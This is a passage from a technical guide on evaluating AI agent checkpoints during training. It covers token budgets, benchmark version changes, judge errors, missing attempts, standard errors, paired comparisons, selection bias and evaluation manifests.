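The difference between greedy and sampled scores also depends on the model. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection*, the two averages were within 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math but 12 to 18 points apart for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, because greedy decoding often left that model repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. Training can make repetition more or less common, so greedy decoding could exaggerate the difference between two checkpoints when only one tends to repeat itself.

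### Token limits and improving models

A token limit that suits one checkpoint can be too low for the next, and a response cut off before its answer can't be graded fairly. Verma describes a mathematics model that looked broken when tested with thinking mode on and a limit of 512 tokens, which often cut off the response before the answer. The model scored 90.5% with thinking mode off, a limit of 2,048 tokens and a stricter way of extracting answers. Because all three settings changed, the comparison doesn't show how much the higher limit contributed.

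Agents can use far more tokens than that. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and two universities, tested six leading models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics and medicine. It also used results from two cybersecurity evaluations that covered ten models.

According to AISI, raising the total budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, scores were still rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report. Those evaluations may therefore stop agents that would have succeeded with more tokens.

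A trend line measured with a small token budget can also understate progress if later models make better use of a large one. AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that larger budgets helped all the models on private cybersecurity tasks, but helped newer ones more. Suppose an early checkpoint solves 30% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 34% with 10 million, while a late one solves 31% and 45%. The gain from training is 1 point with the small budget and 11 with the large one. A team that used only the small budget would see an almost flat line while the model learned to do longer work.

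AISI compared released models, which differ more than neighboring checkpoints do. The effect also doesn't appear on every benchmark. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that all the models stopped improving within the standard budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. More tokens helped most when agents could check their own work, for example by running code. Software agents can usually do this, so their scores are likely to be sensitive to the token budget.

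Stored trajectories can show how much a limit affects scores. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, calculates what completed attempts would have scored if they had stopped at a lower budget. Because each budget is applied to the same attempts, random differences between runs don't affect the comparison. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, some models' scores fell much more than others' at lower budgets.

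The method can only estimate results for limits lower than the one used in the original run. DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing from a larger budget on Cybench, but its original run had a low limit, so there was little extra work to examine. Recalculating also assumes that the agent would have worked in the same way under the lower limit. This seems reasonable if the agent doesn't know its budget, but an agent that can see how many tokens it has left may hurry.

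### Websites, packages and simulated users

Some tasks change because they depend on services outside the team's control. A web task may ask for a price on a page that later moves or disappears. A task can also become easier if somebody publishes the benchmark's answers and an agent finds them with a search tool, which can raise later scores if nobody notices the leak. Epoch AI says evaluators therefore have to keep updating a list of banned sites. Adding a site to that list halfway through training can lower later scores.

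Package registries, the online collections from which programs such as pip download software, cause similar trouble. If an agent installs a package without specifying a version, it usually gets the newest compatible one. A new release may have removed a function that the task needs, or may use more memory. A command that worked in March can then fail in April, even if it comes from the same checkpoint.

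Verma reports a related case in which a result couldn't be reproduced because software that the experiment depended on had changed, though the discrepancy looked like ordinary variation between random seeds. Running more seeds would have given a more precise measurement of the changed setup without revealing the cause.

Simulated users are another outside part of the evaluation. In tau-bench, a second language model plays the customer, and Epoch AI says the choice of this model can have a sizable effect on the score. A more helpful simulated customer may volunteer an order number that another would give only when asked. If the company behind that model updates it, the agent faces a different customer even though the tasks haven't changed.

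Epoch AI compared companies that serve GLM-4.6 by running the model on tau-bench as both the agent and the customer. The same company always served both, so switching companies changed both sides of the conversation, and the score can't show which side mattered more.

Wang and colleagues use a scripted student in their main test, with fixed follow-up messages and set answers to the agent's questions. The script behaves the same way at update 10 and update 250, which makes checkpoints easier to compare. But it is less like a real student, who might misunderstand the explanation or change the subject.

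### New versions of a benchmark

Benchmark developers also change the tasks on purpose. In 2026, researchers tested models in training on at least three versions of Terminal-Bench. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used version 2.0 for a method that trains a model while another model rewrites its harness. The Maco-RL team used version 2.1. *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used version 4.0 for a method that speeds up reinforcement learning.

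ThunderSync's comparisons remain valid because it tested every training method with the same benchmark version, harness and budget. At equal training cost, its method beat a common alternative by 1.5 to 2.0 points on Terminal-Bench. But its scores aren't comparable with Maco-RL's, even though both teams trained Qwen3.8-27B, because a difference could come from the training or from the benchmark version.

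Even a small revision to a benchmark can change a checkpoint's score. Suppose a new version replaces 10 of 89 tasks. If a checkpoint solved four of the old ten and solves seven of the new ten, its score rises by 3.4 points without any training. The number of tasks doesn't show which version was used, since Chen and colleagues ran 89 tasks from version 2.0 and Maco-RL ran 89 from version 2.1.

Some revisions are harder to refuse because they correct faulty tasks, like the ones OpenAI's 2026 audit found in SWE-bench Verified. A team that learns of such faults partway through a training run can't use a single series of scores both to get the better test that comes from fixing the tasks and to keep results comparable across checkpoints.

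Removing broken tasks also changes the size of a gain. Suppose 50 tasks out of 500 have tests that no patch can pass. Checkpoint 1 solves 300 tasks and checkpoint 2 solves 330, for scores of 60% and 66%. Removing the 50 impossible tasks raises the scores to 66.7% and 73.3%, and the gain from 6 points to 6.7. The order of the checkpoints can't change in this case, because both failed all 50 of the removed tasks.

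Repairing those tasks is less predictable, because the old tests may have rejected more correct patches from one checkpoint than from the other. If checkpoint 1 had 45 correct patches among the 50 tasks and checkpoint 2 had 10, the scores would become 69% and 68%, and the order would reverse. This example is extreme, but it shows why a team can't correct old scores by multiplying them by a constant. If the team saved the patches, it can run the corrected tests on them without rerunning the agents.

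### Full credit, partial credit and repeated attempts

Binary scoring gives credit only when an attempt solves the whole task, while partial credit also counts incomplete work. The choice between them can change which checkpoint scores higher. Suppose there are ten tasks with ten tests each. Checkpoint 1 passes every test on four tasks and none on the others, so it scores 40% under both rules. Checkpoint 2 passes every test on three tasks and six tests on each of the other seven, so it scores 30% with binary scoring and 72% with partial credit.

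Wang and colleagues' tutoring agent gives a real example. Strict success requires good teaching content and correct handling of the student's files and records. A separate quality score, out of 100, moved in the opposite direction during training:

| Training update | Strict success | Quality score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 52.2% | 98.0 |
| 240 | 78.9% | 95.5 |
| 250 | 80.6% | 94.7 |

The agent became much better at leaving records alone when it had no reason to change them, and perhaps slightly worse at teaching. Both columns are correct, but a chart that switched from one to the other would make no sense. The two FeatureBench measures in the Maco-RL experiments conflicted similarly.

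A score's meaning can also change while its name stays the same. In CoHARL, each harness reports a field called "test_score". In the original harness, this is the share of tests that passed, but some later versions use the field for the training reward, which can include credit for behavior such as running a test after an edit. Chen and colleagues use the field to filter training data and use strict success for their published results, so those results aren't affected. But if a dashboard plotted the field over time, the line could rise because of the new definition.

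When a model attempts each task several times, the evaluator must also choose how to combine the results. Chen and colleagues average three attempts on their main benchmark, while Kang and colleagues report pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each task on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, its average is 40% but its pass@3 is 78%. Both numbers are 40% if it always solves the same 40% of tasks and never solves the rest.

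Training can therefore raise one number and lower the other. In one of Verma's experiments, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt by about 2 points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by about 3. The model became more consistent but solved a smaller range of problems, which someone looking only at the rising average could easily miss.

### Changing the judge

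When a language model grades the work, replacing that model can change the score. Wang and colleagues used a judge without reasoning for the tests during training and one with reasoning for their final results. At update 250, the main score, which gives the task categories different weights, was 80.03% with the first judge and 80.74% with the second. In both evaluations 145 of 180 attempts passed, so the passes must have been spread differently across the categories.

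This gap of 0.71 points is reassuring only for tests like this one, where the judge had limited influence because fixed checks of the agent's files and records decided most of the failures. In the final evaluation of the original model, 77 of the 88 failed attempts had passed the judge. The score could move much more in a test where the judge alone decides the result.

A judge can make two kinds of mistakes. If $p$ is the true success rate, $a$ is the share of correct work that the judge rejects and $b$ is the share of incorrect work that it accepts, the measured score is

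$$p(1-a) + (1-p)b.$$

In a hypothetical example, a lenient judge accepts 20% of incorrect work and a more careful one accepts 2%. Both reject 2% of correct work. Two checkpoints have true success rates of 20% and 80%.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Measured gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True success rate | 20.0% | 80.0% | 60.0 points |
| Lenient judge | 35.6% | 82.4% | 46.8 points |
| Careful judge | 21.2% | 78.8% | 57.6 points |

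The careful judge lowers the early score by 14.4 points and the late one by 3.6, because the early checkpoint produces more incorrect work for a lenient judge to accept. If the team switches from the lenient judge to the careful one between the two tests, it measures a gain of 43.2 points. Even though the careful judge is better, this result is less accurate than the gain the team would measure by using either judge for both tests.

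Simple answer-extracting programs sometimes have the same problem. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, switching between a strict and a lenient parser changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points. But Verma found that a lenient parser that took the last number in a response sometimes gave credit for answers the model hadn't really given. The difference probably depends on how consistently a model formats its answers, which is one of the first things training tends to improve.

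### Attempts that never return a result

Some attempts end without a score because a container crashed or a server stopped responding. A team can count them as failures, leave them out or run them again. Each choice gives a different score for the same results.

Chen and colleagues describe their scoring rule for Terminal-Bench 2.0 unusually clearly. They average the returned attempts for each task, then average across all tasks. A task with no returned attempts scores zero. In four of their evaluations, they planned three attempts at each of 89 tasks, or 267 attempts per evaluation. The numbers of attempts that returned were 267, 255, 261 and 265.

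This example uses the evaluation with 12 missing attempts and an invented figure of 100 successes among the 255 returned attempts. The table shows the score if four tasks lost all three attempts, and if 12 tasks lost one attempt each. The second case assumes that nine of the successes came from those 12 tasks.

| Counting rule | Four tasks lost all three | Twelve tasks lost one each |
|---|---:|---:|
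| Missing attempts count as failures | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Successes divided by returned attempts | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| Chen and colleagues' rule | 37.5% | 39.1% |

For the first row, the calculation is 100/267, and for the second it is 100/255. Under the third rule, when four tasks lose everything, the other 85 tasks contribute a total of 100/3, and dividing by 89 gives 37.5%. When 12 tasks lose one attempt each, their nine successes count for one half instead of one third, so the score is

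$$\frac{91/3 + 9/2}{89} = 39.1\%.$$

The third rule therefore gives scores 1.7 points apart for the same number of successes and the same number of missing attempts. That gap is more than half the 3.1-point lead on Terminal-Bench that CoHARL's final agent had over a version that improved only the harness. The paper doesn't match the four counts to those scores, so missing attempts could have affected the lead or had little to do with it.

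Leaving out missing attempts assumes that they would have succeeded about as often as the rest. Anthropic's results suggest otherwise, since most attempts that crashed under the strict memory limit would have failed anyway. Suppose 5.8% of attempts crash and a fifth of those would have succeeded. If the score is 50% with crashes counted as failures, the correct score is 51.2%. Leaving the crashes out gives 53.1%, which is further from the correct score.

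Rerunning the attempts is the best option when the crash had nothing to do with the agent. If the agent caused the crash by filling the memory, a second try gives it an extra chance that other agents didn't need. A team may have to read the logs to tell which happened. The choice can matter a lot, as it did for the gap between harnesses in Starace's GAIA experiment.

Missing judgments cause a smaller version of the problem. Wang and colleagues report that 93.9% of attempts had acceptable teaching content both before training (169 of 180) and after it (168 of 179, because one attempt had no judgment). If that attempt counted as a failure, the second figure would be 93.3%. The difference hardly matters here, but it would matter more if a busy judging service returned nothing for 20 attempts.

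### Changes that nobody has explained

Sometimes a team can't tell from its scores what changed. In an archived CoHARL run, Chen and colleagues tested the model on 32 development tasks every ten steps. It scored 25% at step 60, 18.75% at step 70, 25% at step 80 and 3.125% at step 90, a drop from eight solved tasks to one in the last ten steps. If the model still had a 25% chance of solving each task, it would solve one or none only about once in a thousand tests.

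According to the logs, all four tests used the same baseline harness. Training could have damaged the model, or something in the setup could have broken. Chen and colleagues don't claim to know what caused the drop. Retesting the step-80 checkpoint would have been a useful start, because another score near 25% would have suggested that the model had got worse, while a score near 3% would have suggested a problem with the setup.

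Verma has a similar problem with a search agent. The same checkpoint averaged 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in a later one, with 500 questions per dataset. With that many questions, random variation alone would rarely produce a 7.7-point gap. The checkpoint ranked first among its versions both times, so Verma keeps the ranking but treats the average as unresolved.

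## Telling a real change between checkpoints from noise

An agent's score can change from one run to the next even when the checkpoint and setup stay the same. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this by running three open models in two harnesses and at two temperatures. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories in all. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, the range quoted earlier. A team that tests once before a stretch of training and once after it could easily see a gain of 2 or 3 points even if the training had no effect.

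The gap between best and worst grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better summary. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

### How one word changes an attempt

Everything a model writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so a small early difference can grow. In two attempts at a task from the Django project, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. Starting at the 94th, it wrote that it would search for a class in one attempt and check the source code in the other. In the first attempt, it then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

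These attempts used temperature 0 (greedy decoding), which still isn't fully repeatable because of the rounding described earlier. At temperature 0, two attempts by DeepSWE-preview, a model fine-tuned for software repair, typically first differed at token 56 instead of token 5. But temperature 0 didn't lower the standard deviation of the score for any of the six model-harness pairs, and in one harness it cut DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes what the test measures.

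On many tasks, the same checkpoint can succeed on one attempt and fail on another. In its own training harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of tasks would produce both successes and failures.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose a checkpoint solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$. The result of one attempt is 1 or 0, and its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$. This is zero for a task that the checkpoint always or never solves, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the chance is 50%. If the attempts are independent and the team runs all $n$ tasks $k$ times, the variances add up and the standard error of the average score is

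$$\text{SE}_{\text{fixed}} = \sqrt{\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{nk}},$$

where the bar means the average over the tasks. With 500 tasks, an average of 0.10 and one run, the standard error is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points. The figure of 0.10 is realistic, since the median standard deviation of 1.5 points corresponds to about 0.11.

A team can estimate $p_i(1-p_i)$ from a few repeated runs. If a checkpoint solves a task in $c$ of $k$ runs, an unbiased estimate is

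$$\frac{c}{k}\left(1-\frac{c}{k}\right)\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

Averaging this over the tasks gives a much more precise estimate of the noise than taking the standard deviation of a few overall scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) simulated five runs of 100 tasks and found that noise estimates from the overall scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the individual tasks. Even with ten runs, a standard deviation computed from overall scores can easily be off by a quarter, so some of the spread between 0.7 and 1.8 points is probably chance too.

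The formula treats the 500 tasks as the only ones that matter. If they stand for a wider population, such as software repairs in general, the score also depends on which tasks happened to get into the benchmark. The standard error is then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{population}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p) + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{k}\right)},$$

where $\text{Var}(p)$ measures how much the success rate differs between tasks. For a checkpoint that scores 50%, the two kinds of variance add up to 0.25, so $\text{Var}(p)$ is 0.15 in this example. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* recommends reporting a related number, the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks (0.15/0.25, or 0.6).

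| Runs per task | Standard error, fixed tasks | Standard error, wider population |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 8 | 0.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.7 points |

Repeating the same tasks therefore does little to support a claim about software repair in general. Miller also warns against counting repeated answers as new questions. Eight runs of 500 tasks produce 4,000 results, but the sample still contains only 500 tasks.

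Related tasks make the population estimate even less certain. A checkpoint that has learned more about one of SWE-bench's 12 projects may improve on many of that project's tasks at once. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times as large as the ordinary standard error. With only 12 projects, the correction for SWE-bench would be rough. The software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

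None of these formulas covers infrastructure effects, which more runs don't average out if the same slow machine affects all of them.

### How many runs a 2-point gain takes

The difference between two scores is noisier than either score. If both checkpoints have the same standard error, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large. In the example, that is 2.0 points when each checkpoint is run once.

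Before running a comparison, a team has to decide how often it can tolerate being wrong. By convention, the test should declare a difference between equal checkpoints no more than 5% of the time, and should detect a real gain of the chosen size 80% of the time (its power). To meet both conditions, the gain has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. With $\delta$ as the gain and $s$ as the standard error of a single run, the number of runs per checkpoint is

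$$k \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

For a gain of 2 points and a standard error of 1.4, this gives about 8 runs per checkpoint. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. The next table gives the smallest gain that a team can reliably detect, assuming the same average of 0.10. The smaller task set is the size of Terminal-Bench.

| Runs per checkpoint | 500 tasks | 89 tasks |
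|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.6 points | 13.3 points |
| 2 | 4.0 points | 9.4 points |
| 4 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |
| 8 | 2.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 32 | 1.0 points | 2.3 points |

Bjarnason and colleagues get similar numbers from their median standard deviation of 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36.

Eight runs at every checkpoint would take a lot of compute. For the 21 checkpoints in the Maco-RL run described earlier, SWE-bench Verified alone would take 84,000 attempts, while the training took 51,200. A team will probably have to accept noisy scores for routine monitoring and save repeated runs for decisions that depend on a small difference between checkpoints.

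Testing many checkpoints also produces false alarms. If 21 checkpoints are equally good, the 20 comparisons between consecutive checkpoints will produce one "significant" change on average at the 5% level. A stricter level reduces false alarms but needs more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain takes 14 runs at the 1% level and 20 at the 0.1% level.

A team shouldn't borrow its noise estimate from someone else's benchmark. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports standard deviations across repeated tests of fixed checkpoints ranging from 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model to 5.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. The number of runs needed to detect a given change grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a team that assumed 0.5 when the true figure was 5.6 would underestimate the runs it needed by a factor of more than 100.

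### Comparing results on the same tasks

When both checkpoints attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task, as Ai2's olmo-eval does, can also reduce the standard error. In this invented example, each checkpoint attempts 500 tasks once.

| | Checkpoint 2 solves | Checkpoint 2 fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checkpoint 1 solves | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Checkpoint 1 fails | 40 | 210 | 250 |
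| Total | 265 | 235 | 500 |

The score rises from 50% to 53%. The 435 tasks with the same result for both checkpoints say nothing about which one is better, so the gain depends on the other 65. With $b$ as the tasks that only checkpoint 2 solves and $c$ as those that only checkpoint 1 solves, the paired standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{500}\sqrt{65-\frac{15^2}{500}} \approx 1.6\text{ points}.$$

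Someone who had only the two overall scores would calculate a binomial standard error of 2.2 points for each and about 3.2 for the difference. That calculation allows for one checkpoint getting an easier set of tasks, which can't happen here because both had the same set. The 3-point gain is 0.9 standard errors without pairing and 1.9 with it. The paired result is much more promising, though it still falls just short of the usual 5% threshold.

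Pairing helps because checkpoints tend to find the same tasks easy or hard. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When two models score about 50%, the gap between them must be 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging over many answers reduces the required gap to 2 to 4 points.

The individual changes are harder to interpret than the total. Even an unchanged checkpoint gains and loses tasks between runs, so the 25 lost tasks may not reflect skills that training damaged. With an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.10, about 100 of 500 results would differ between two runs of the same checkpoint, 50 in each direction. The checkpoints in this example must vary less from run to run, since only 65 results differed, but most of the changes could still be chance. Before investigating a lost task, the team should run it a few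 more times with both checkpoints.

Pairing doesn't entirely remove the question of whether a gain would carry over to other tasks. Training can help with some tasks and hurt with others, so the average gain depends on the mix. Miller's formula for a paired comparison includes this:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{k}\right)}.$$

Here $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the average $p(1-p)$ of the two checkpoints, and $\omega$ is the standard deviation across tasks of the true change in success rate.

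Wang estimated both parts for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified. The error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from random attempts. At that ratio, detecting a 2-point gain in the running example takes about 10 runs per checkpoint instead of 8, so the distinction between these tasks and tasks in general hardly matters. But this is one comparison, and training that changes an agent's habits could affect tasks very unevenly. If $\omega$ were 15 points, the team would need about 67 runs. Above 16 points, no number of runs would be enough, and the team would need more tasks.

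A chart of scores doesn't show this problem, because every point on it comes from the same tasks. Two training runs can produce smooth, clearly separated lines on 100 tasks and still rank in the opposite order on another 100.

### A test with 36 questions

Verma first chose checkpoints of a search agent using about 36 questions from each dataset. The best-looking checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. With 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and some neighboring checkpoints changed order in the ranking. The larger test confirmed that v5, one version of the training method, was the best of its family, but it did not confirm most of the smaller differences that had guided the choice of checkpoint.

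For a score near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±16 points with 36 questions and ±4.4 with 500. Suppose the true scores of two checkpoints are 50% and 55%. Without pairing, the weaker one would score higher about a third of the time with 36 questions and about 6% of the time with 500.

Five hundred questions may be too few to tell whether a 5-point gap between checkpoints is real, unless the team compares the answers question by question. Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing between checkpoints because the margin of error, ±4.4 points, is smaller than a 5-point gap. But that margin applies to a single score, and the margin for the difference between two such scores is ±6.2 points without pairing.

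Noise alone could explain the size of the fall on each dataset. A drop of 11.1 points is about 1.3 standard errors for a 36-question test, and 6.7 points is less than one. The setup may also have changed, since Verma's two 500-question tests of v5 disagreed too. But both scores fell, and there was reason to expect that because Verma had picked the checkpoint that looked best on the small test.

### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

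Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the ten will be about 3 points too high on average, because it is the one with the luckiest error. The average overestimate would be about 1.1 points with two checkpoints and about 3.8 with 21. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, point out that choosing the highest score also invalidates the usual confidence interval, which assumes the result wasn't chosen for being high.

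Real checkpoints usually differ somewhat. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for choosing among proposed changes to an AI system, and it works for checkpoints too. Leaving aside any error that all the candidates share, the winner's score is too high by an average of

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. The factor $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws. If the checkpoints are equally good, $h^2$ is 0, and the result is 2 × 1.54, or 3.1 points.

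If the true scores also had a standard deviation of 2 points, $h^2$ would be 0.5 and $\sigma$ would be 2.8. The highest-scoring checkpoint would then look about 4.4 points better than the average checkpoint but really be only 2.2 points better. Picking it would still be the right choice.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection bias in randomized experiments, found in simulations that the bias is largest when the candidates are nearly tied and the noise is high. Both conditions often hold for neighboring checkpoints on an agentic test.

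*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives a measured example, with edits to a harness instead of checkpoints. In three rounds, the selected edits scored 31.6%, 32.7% and 32.3%, but the same harnesses scored 28.2%, 28.8% and 30.5% when retested. Each round had only two candidates, so by the paper's own noise estimate, choosing the better one should have added less than a point. These rounds may have been unusually unlucky, or the noise was larger than the researchers estimated.

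A lucky score also distorts later comparisons. In another series from that paper, one such score became the reference, and the researchers then rejected eight edits in a row whose scores were within noise of it. Likewise, after a lucky result at step 100, ordinary scores at steps 110 and 120 can look like a decline and could trigger an automatic stopping rule.

The same caution applies to the peaks in the Maco-RL run. With a standard error of 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, the best of 21 equally good checkpoints would score about 2.7 points above its true score by luck. Four benchmarks all peaked at step 130 or 150, which is better evidence than any single peak because luck on one benchmark shouldn't carry over to another.

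### Testing the winner again

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint again and report only the new score. New attempts at the same tasks remove the luck in the first attempts. New tasks also remove any advantage the checkpoint had because the original tasks happened to suit it.

A team can estimate this second advantage by splitting its tasks. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) chooses a checkpoint on one half of the questions and scores it on both halves. Any extra gain on the half used for choosing is an estimate of the selection bias. In simulations in *Valuing Winners*, splitting the data brought the bias close to zero but left less data for each step, which matters with only 89 tasks.

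*Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a study of agents that work in a command line, selects the checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks and uses Terminal-Bench only for the reported scores. Each selected checkpoint attempts every task five times in each of three rounds, so readers can also see how much the score varies when the weights are fixed.

*FC-SWE* (2026) only partly separates the tasks used to choose a checkpoint from those used to score it. It chose its reported checkpoint, from step 67, partly by performance on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A score on all 500 tasks would include those 100, so it could be slightly too high. Because the other 400 tasks would dilute the effect, a score 5 points too high on the 100 would raise the total by only 1 point.

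A team can retest only the checkpoints that scored highest. With the earlier standard error of 1.4 points, the highest score among ten equally good checkpoints would be about 2.2 points too high after one run each. If the team then ran the top three another eight times each and used only the new results, the highest score among those three would be about 0.4 points too high. The whole procedure would take 17,000 attempts, compared with 40,000 for running all ten checkpoints eight times.

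### Averaging neighboring checkpoints

Scores also vary because the weights keep changing. Each training step pushes the model toward the examples it has just seen, which can slightly help or hurt a particular skill without any lasting trend. Repeated runs of one checkpoint can't average this out, because they all use the same weights.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation in base models on 30 knowledge, mathematics and code benchmarks. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the multiple-choice test ARC Challenge varied by up to 1.7 points. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 0.4 points, which is small compared with the 1.4 points from random attempts in the SWE-bench example. However, the experiments didn't test agents, which could be more sensitive to small changes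 in the weights.

The researchers also tried averaging the scores of a model's last few checkpoints. They measured how often the training data that produced the better of two small models also produced the better large model. For the average score across all 30 benchmarks, this happened 68.9% of the time when they used only final checkpoints and 71.3% when they averaged checkpoints for both model sizes. For most individual benchmarks, the improvement was less than one point. Averaging also made it easier to predict, partway through training, which of two runs would end up ahead.

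Wang's comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified suggests that the benefit of averaging results over checkpoints can be larger for agents. With one attempt per task at a single checkpoint, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5, making the difference clear. It would have risen to 3.8 if all the noise had been independent between checkpoints. Averaging needs no extra attempts if the team has already tested the checkpoints.

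Averaging also has drawbacks. If the score rises by 1 point per checkpoint, an average of the latest five scores is 2 points behind the newest score. Averaging can also hide a sudden failure like the one in the CoHARL run. A team has to ship a single checkpoint, so it can use the average to find a good stretch of training, then choose a checkpoint from the middle of that stretch and test it again. A stretch of good scores is more convincing than a single peak, and both of the training runs behind the shipped Copilot models had an unbroken series of checkpoints that each passed at least 18 of the 19 cases.

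### Variation between training runs

Testing one checkpoint many times can show that it is better than another, but not that the same training recipe would produce the gain again. A second training run with a different random seed may use the data in another order and produce a better or worse model. To compare two recipes, Verma uses the same formula as for repeated tests, but with the standard deviation between training runs instead of between tests. That standard deviation was about 5 points in Verma's experiments, so detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 training runs per recipe, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99.

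Those numbers may be too pessimistic for larger tests. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) repeated its reinforcement learning and also tested its main checkpoint twice, to separate variation in training from variation in testing. Across training runs, scores varied by 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks. The paper attributes most of this to noise in the tests. That seems plausible, because 1.5 points is no more than Bjarnason and colleagues saw when they tested the same weights repeatedly. But two tests of one checkpoint give only a rough estimate of the test noise, so the paper could easily have missed smaller differences between training runs.

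## Freezing the setup and changing it without breaking the series

A team can attribute a change in the score to training only if it keeps the evaluation setup fixed and records it. But most teams will want to change the setup before training ends, and they then need to know how much of the next jump in the score comes from the new setup.

### Writing the setup down

A frozen setup needs a manifest, a file that lists the weights under test and the exact version or value of everything else that affects the score. This is a short invented example for a software repair test:

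```
series:      repair-v1
checkpoint:  step 120, sha256:41be...
harness:     commit 7c1e09a
prompts:     sha256:e03d...
tasks:       list of 500, sha256:a97f...
containers:  500 image digests, in images.lock
grader:      commit 55d0b12
serving:     engine build 3f8a61c, 8 GPUs, 16-bit weights
decoding:    temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, thinking on
budgets:     250 steps, 2M tokens, 3 hours, 60 s per command
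machines:    4 CPUs, 8 GB reserved, 24 GB hard limit
crashes:     rerun once, then count as failures
repeats:     1 attempt per task
analysis:    commit b620c4e, pass@1
```

A commit identifies one exact version of a program's source code. A digest, such as a string that begins with "sha256", is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if a single byte changes. Container images need digests because a name ending in "latest" may point to one image in March and a different one in April.

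Within one series, the manifests should differ only in the checkpoint line. Verma describes a manifest "you can diff", meaning that a program can compare two copies and print the lines that don't match. When an evaluation won't reproduce, Verma recommends first checking the sample size, the decoding settings and the program that extracts answers. With a manifest for each run, that check takes seconds.

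A manifest is only useful if the team can still run what it lists. A package registry may delete an old release, so the team should store its own copies of the packages, container images and serving software. It can't freeze a live website this way, but it can save the pages a task needs or leave that task out of the trend line. A judge or simulated user that runs on another company's servers is also hard to freeze, because the company can change the model without changing its name. The team can avoid this problem by using an open model and saving its weights.

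The manifest also leaves out conditions that nobody sets, such as how busy the servers are, so machine conditions can differ greatly between two runs with identical manifests. It helps to log the generation speed and the number of timeouts and failed containers with each run.

### Which changes start a new version

NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Gym, its evaluation toolkit, defines a benchmark as a repeatable, versioned evaluation with a declared set of tasks, prompt configuration, metrics and comparison protocol. A change that affects comparison produces a new version of the benchmark. This rule is more practical than never changing anything, because a team can fix a faulty task as long as it doesn't treat the new scores as part of the old series.

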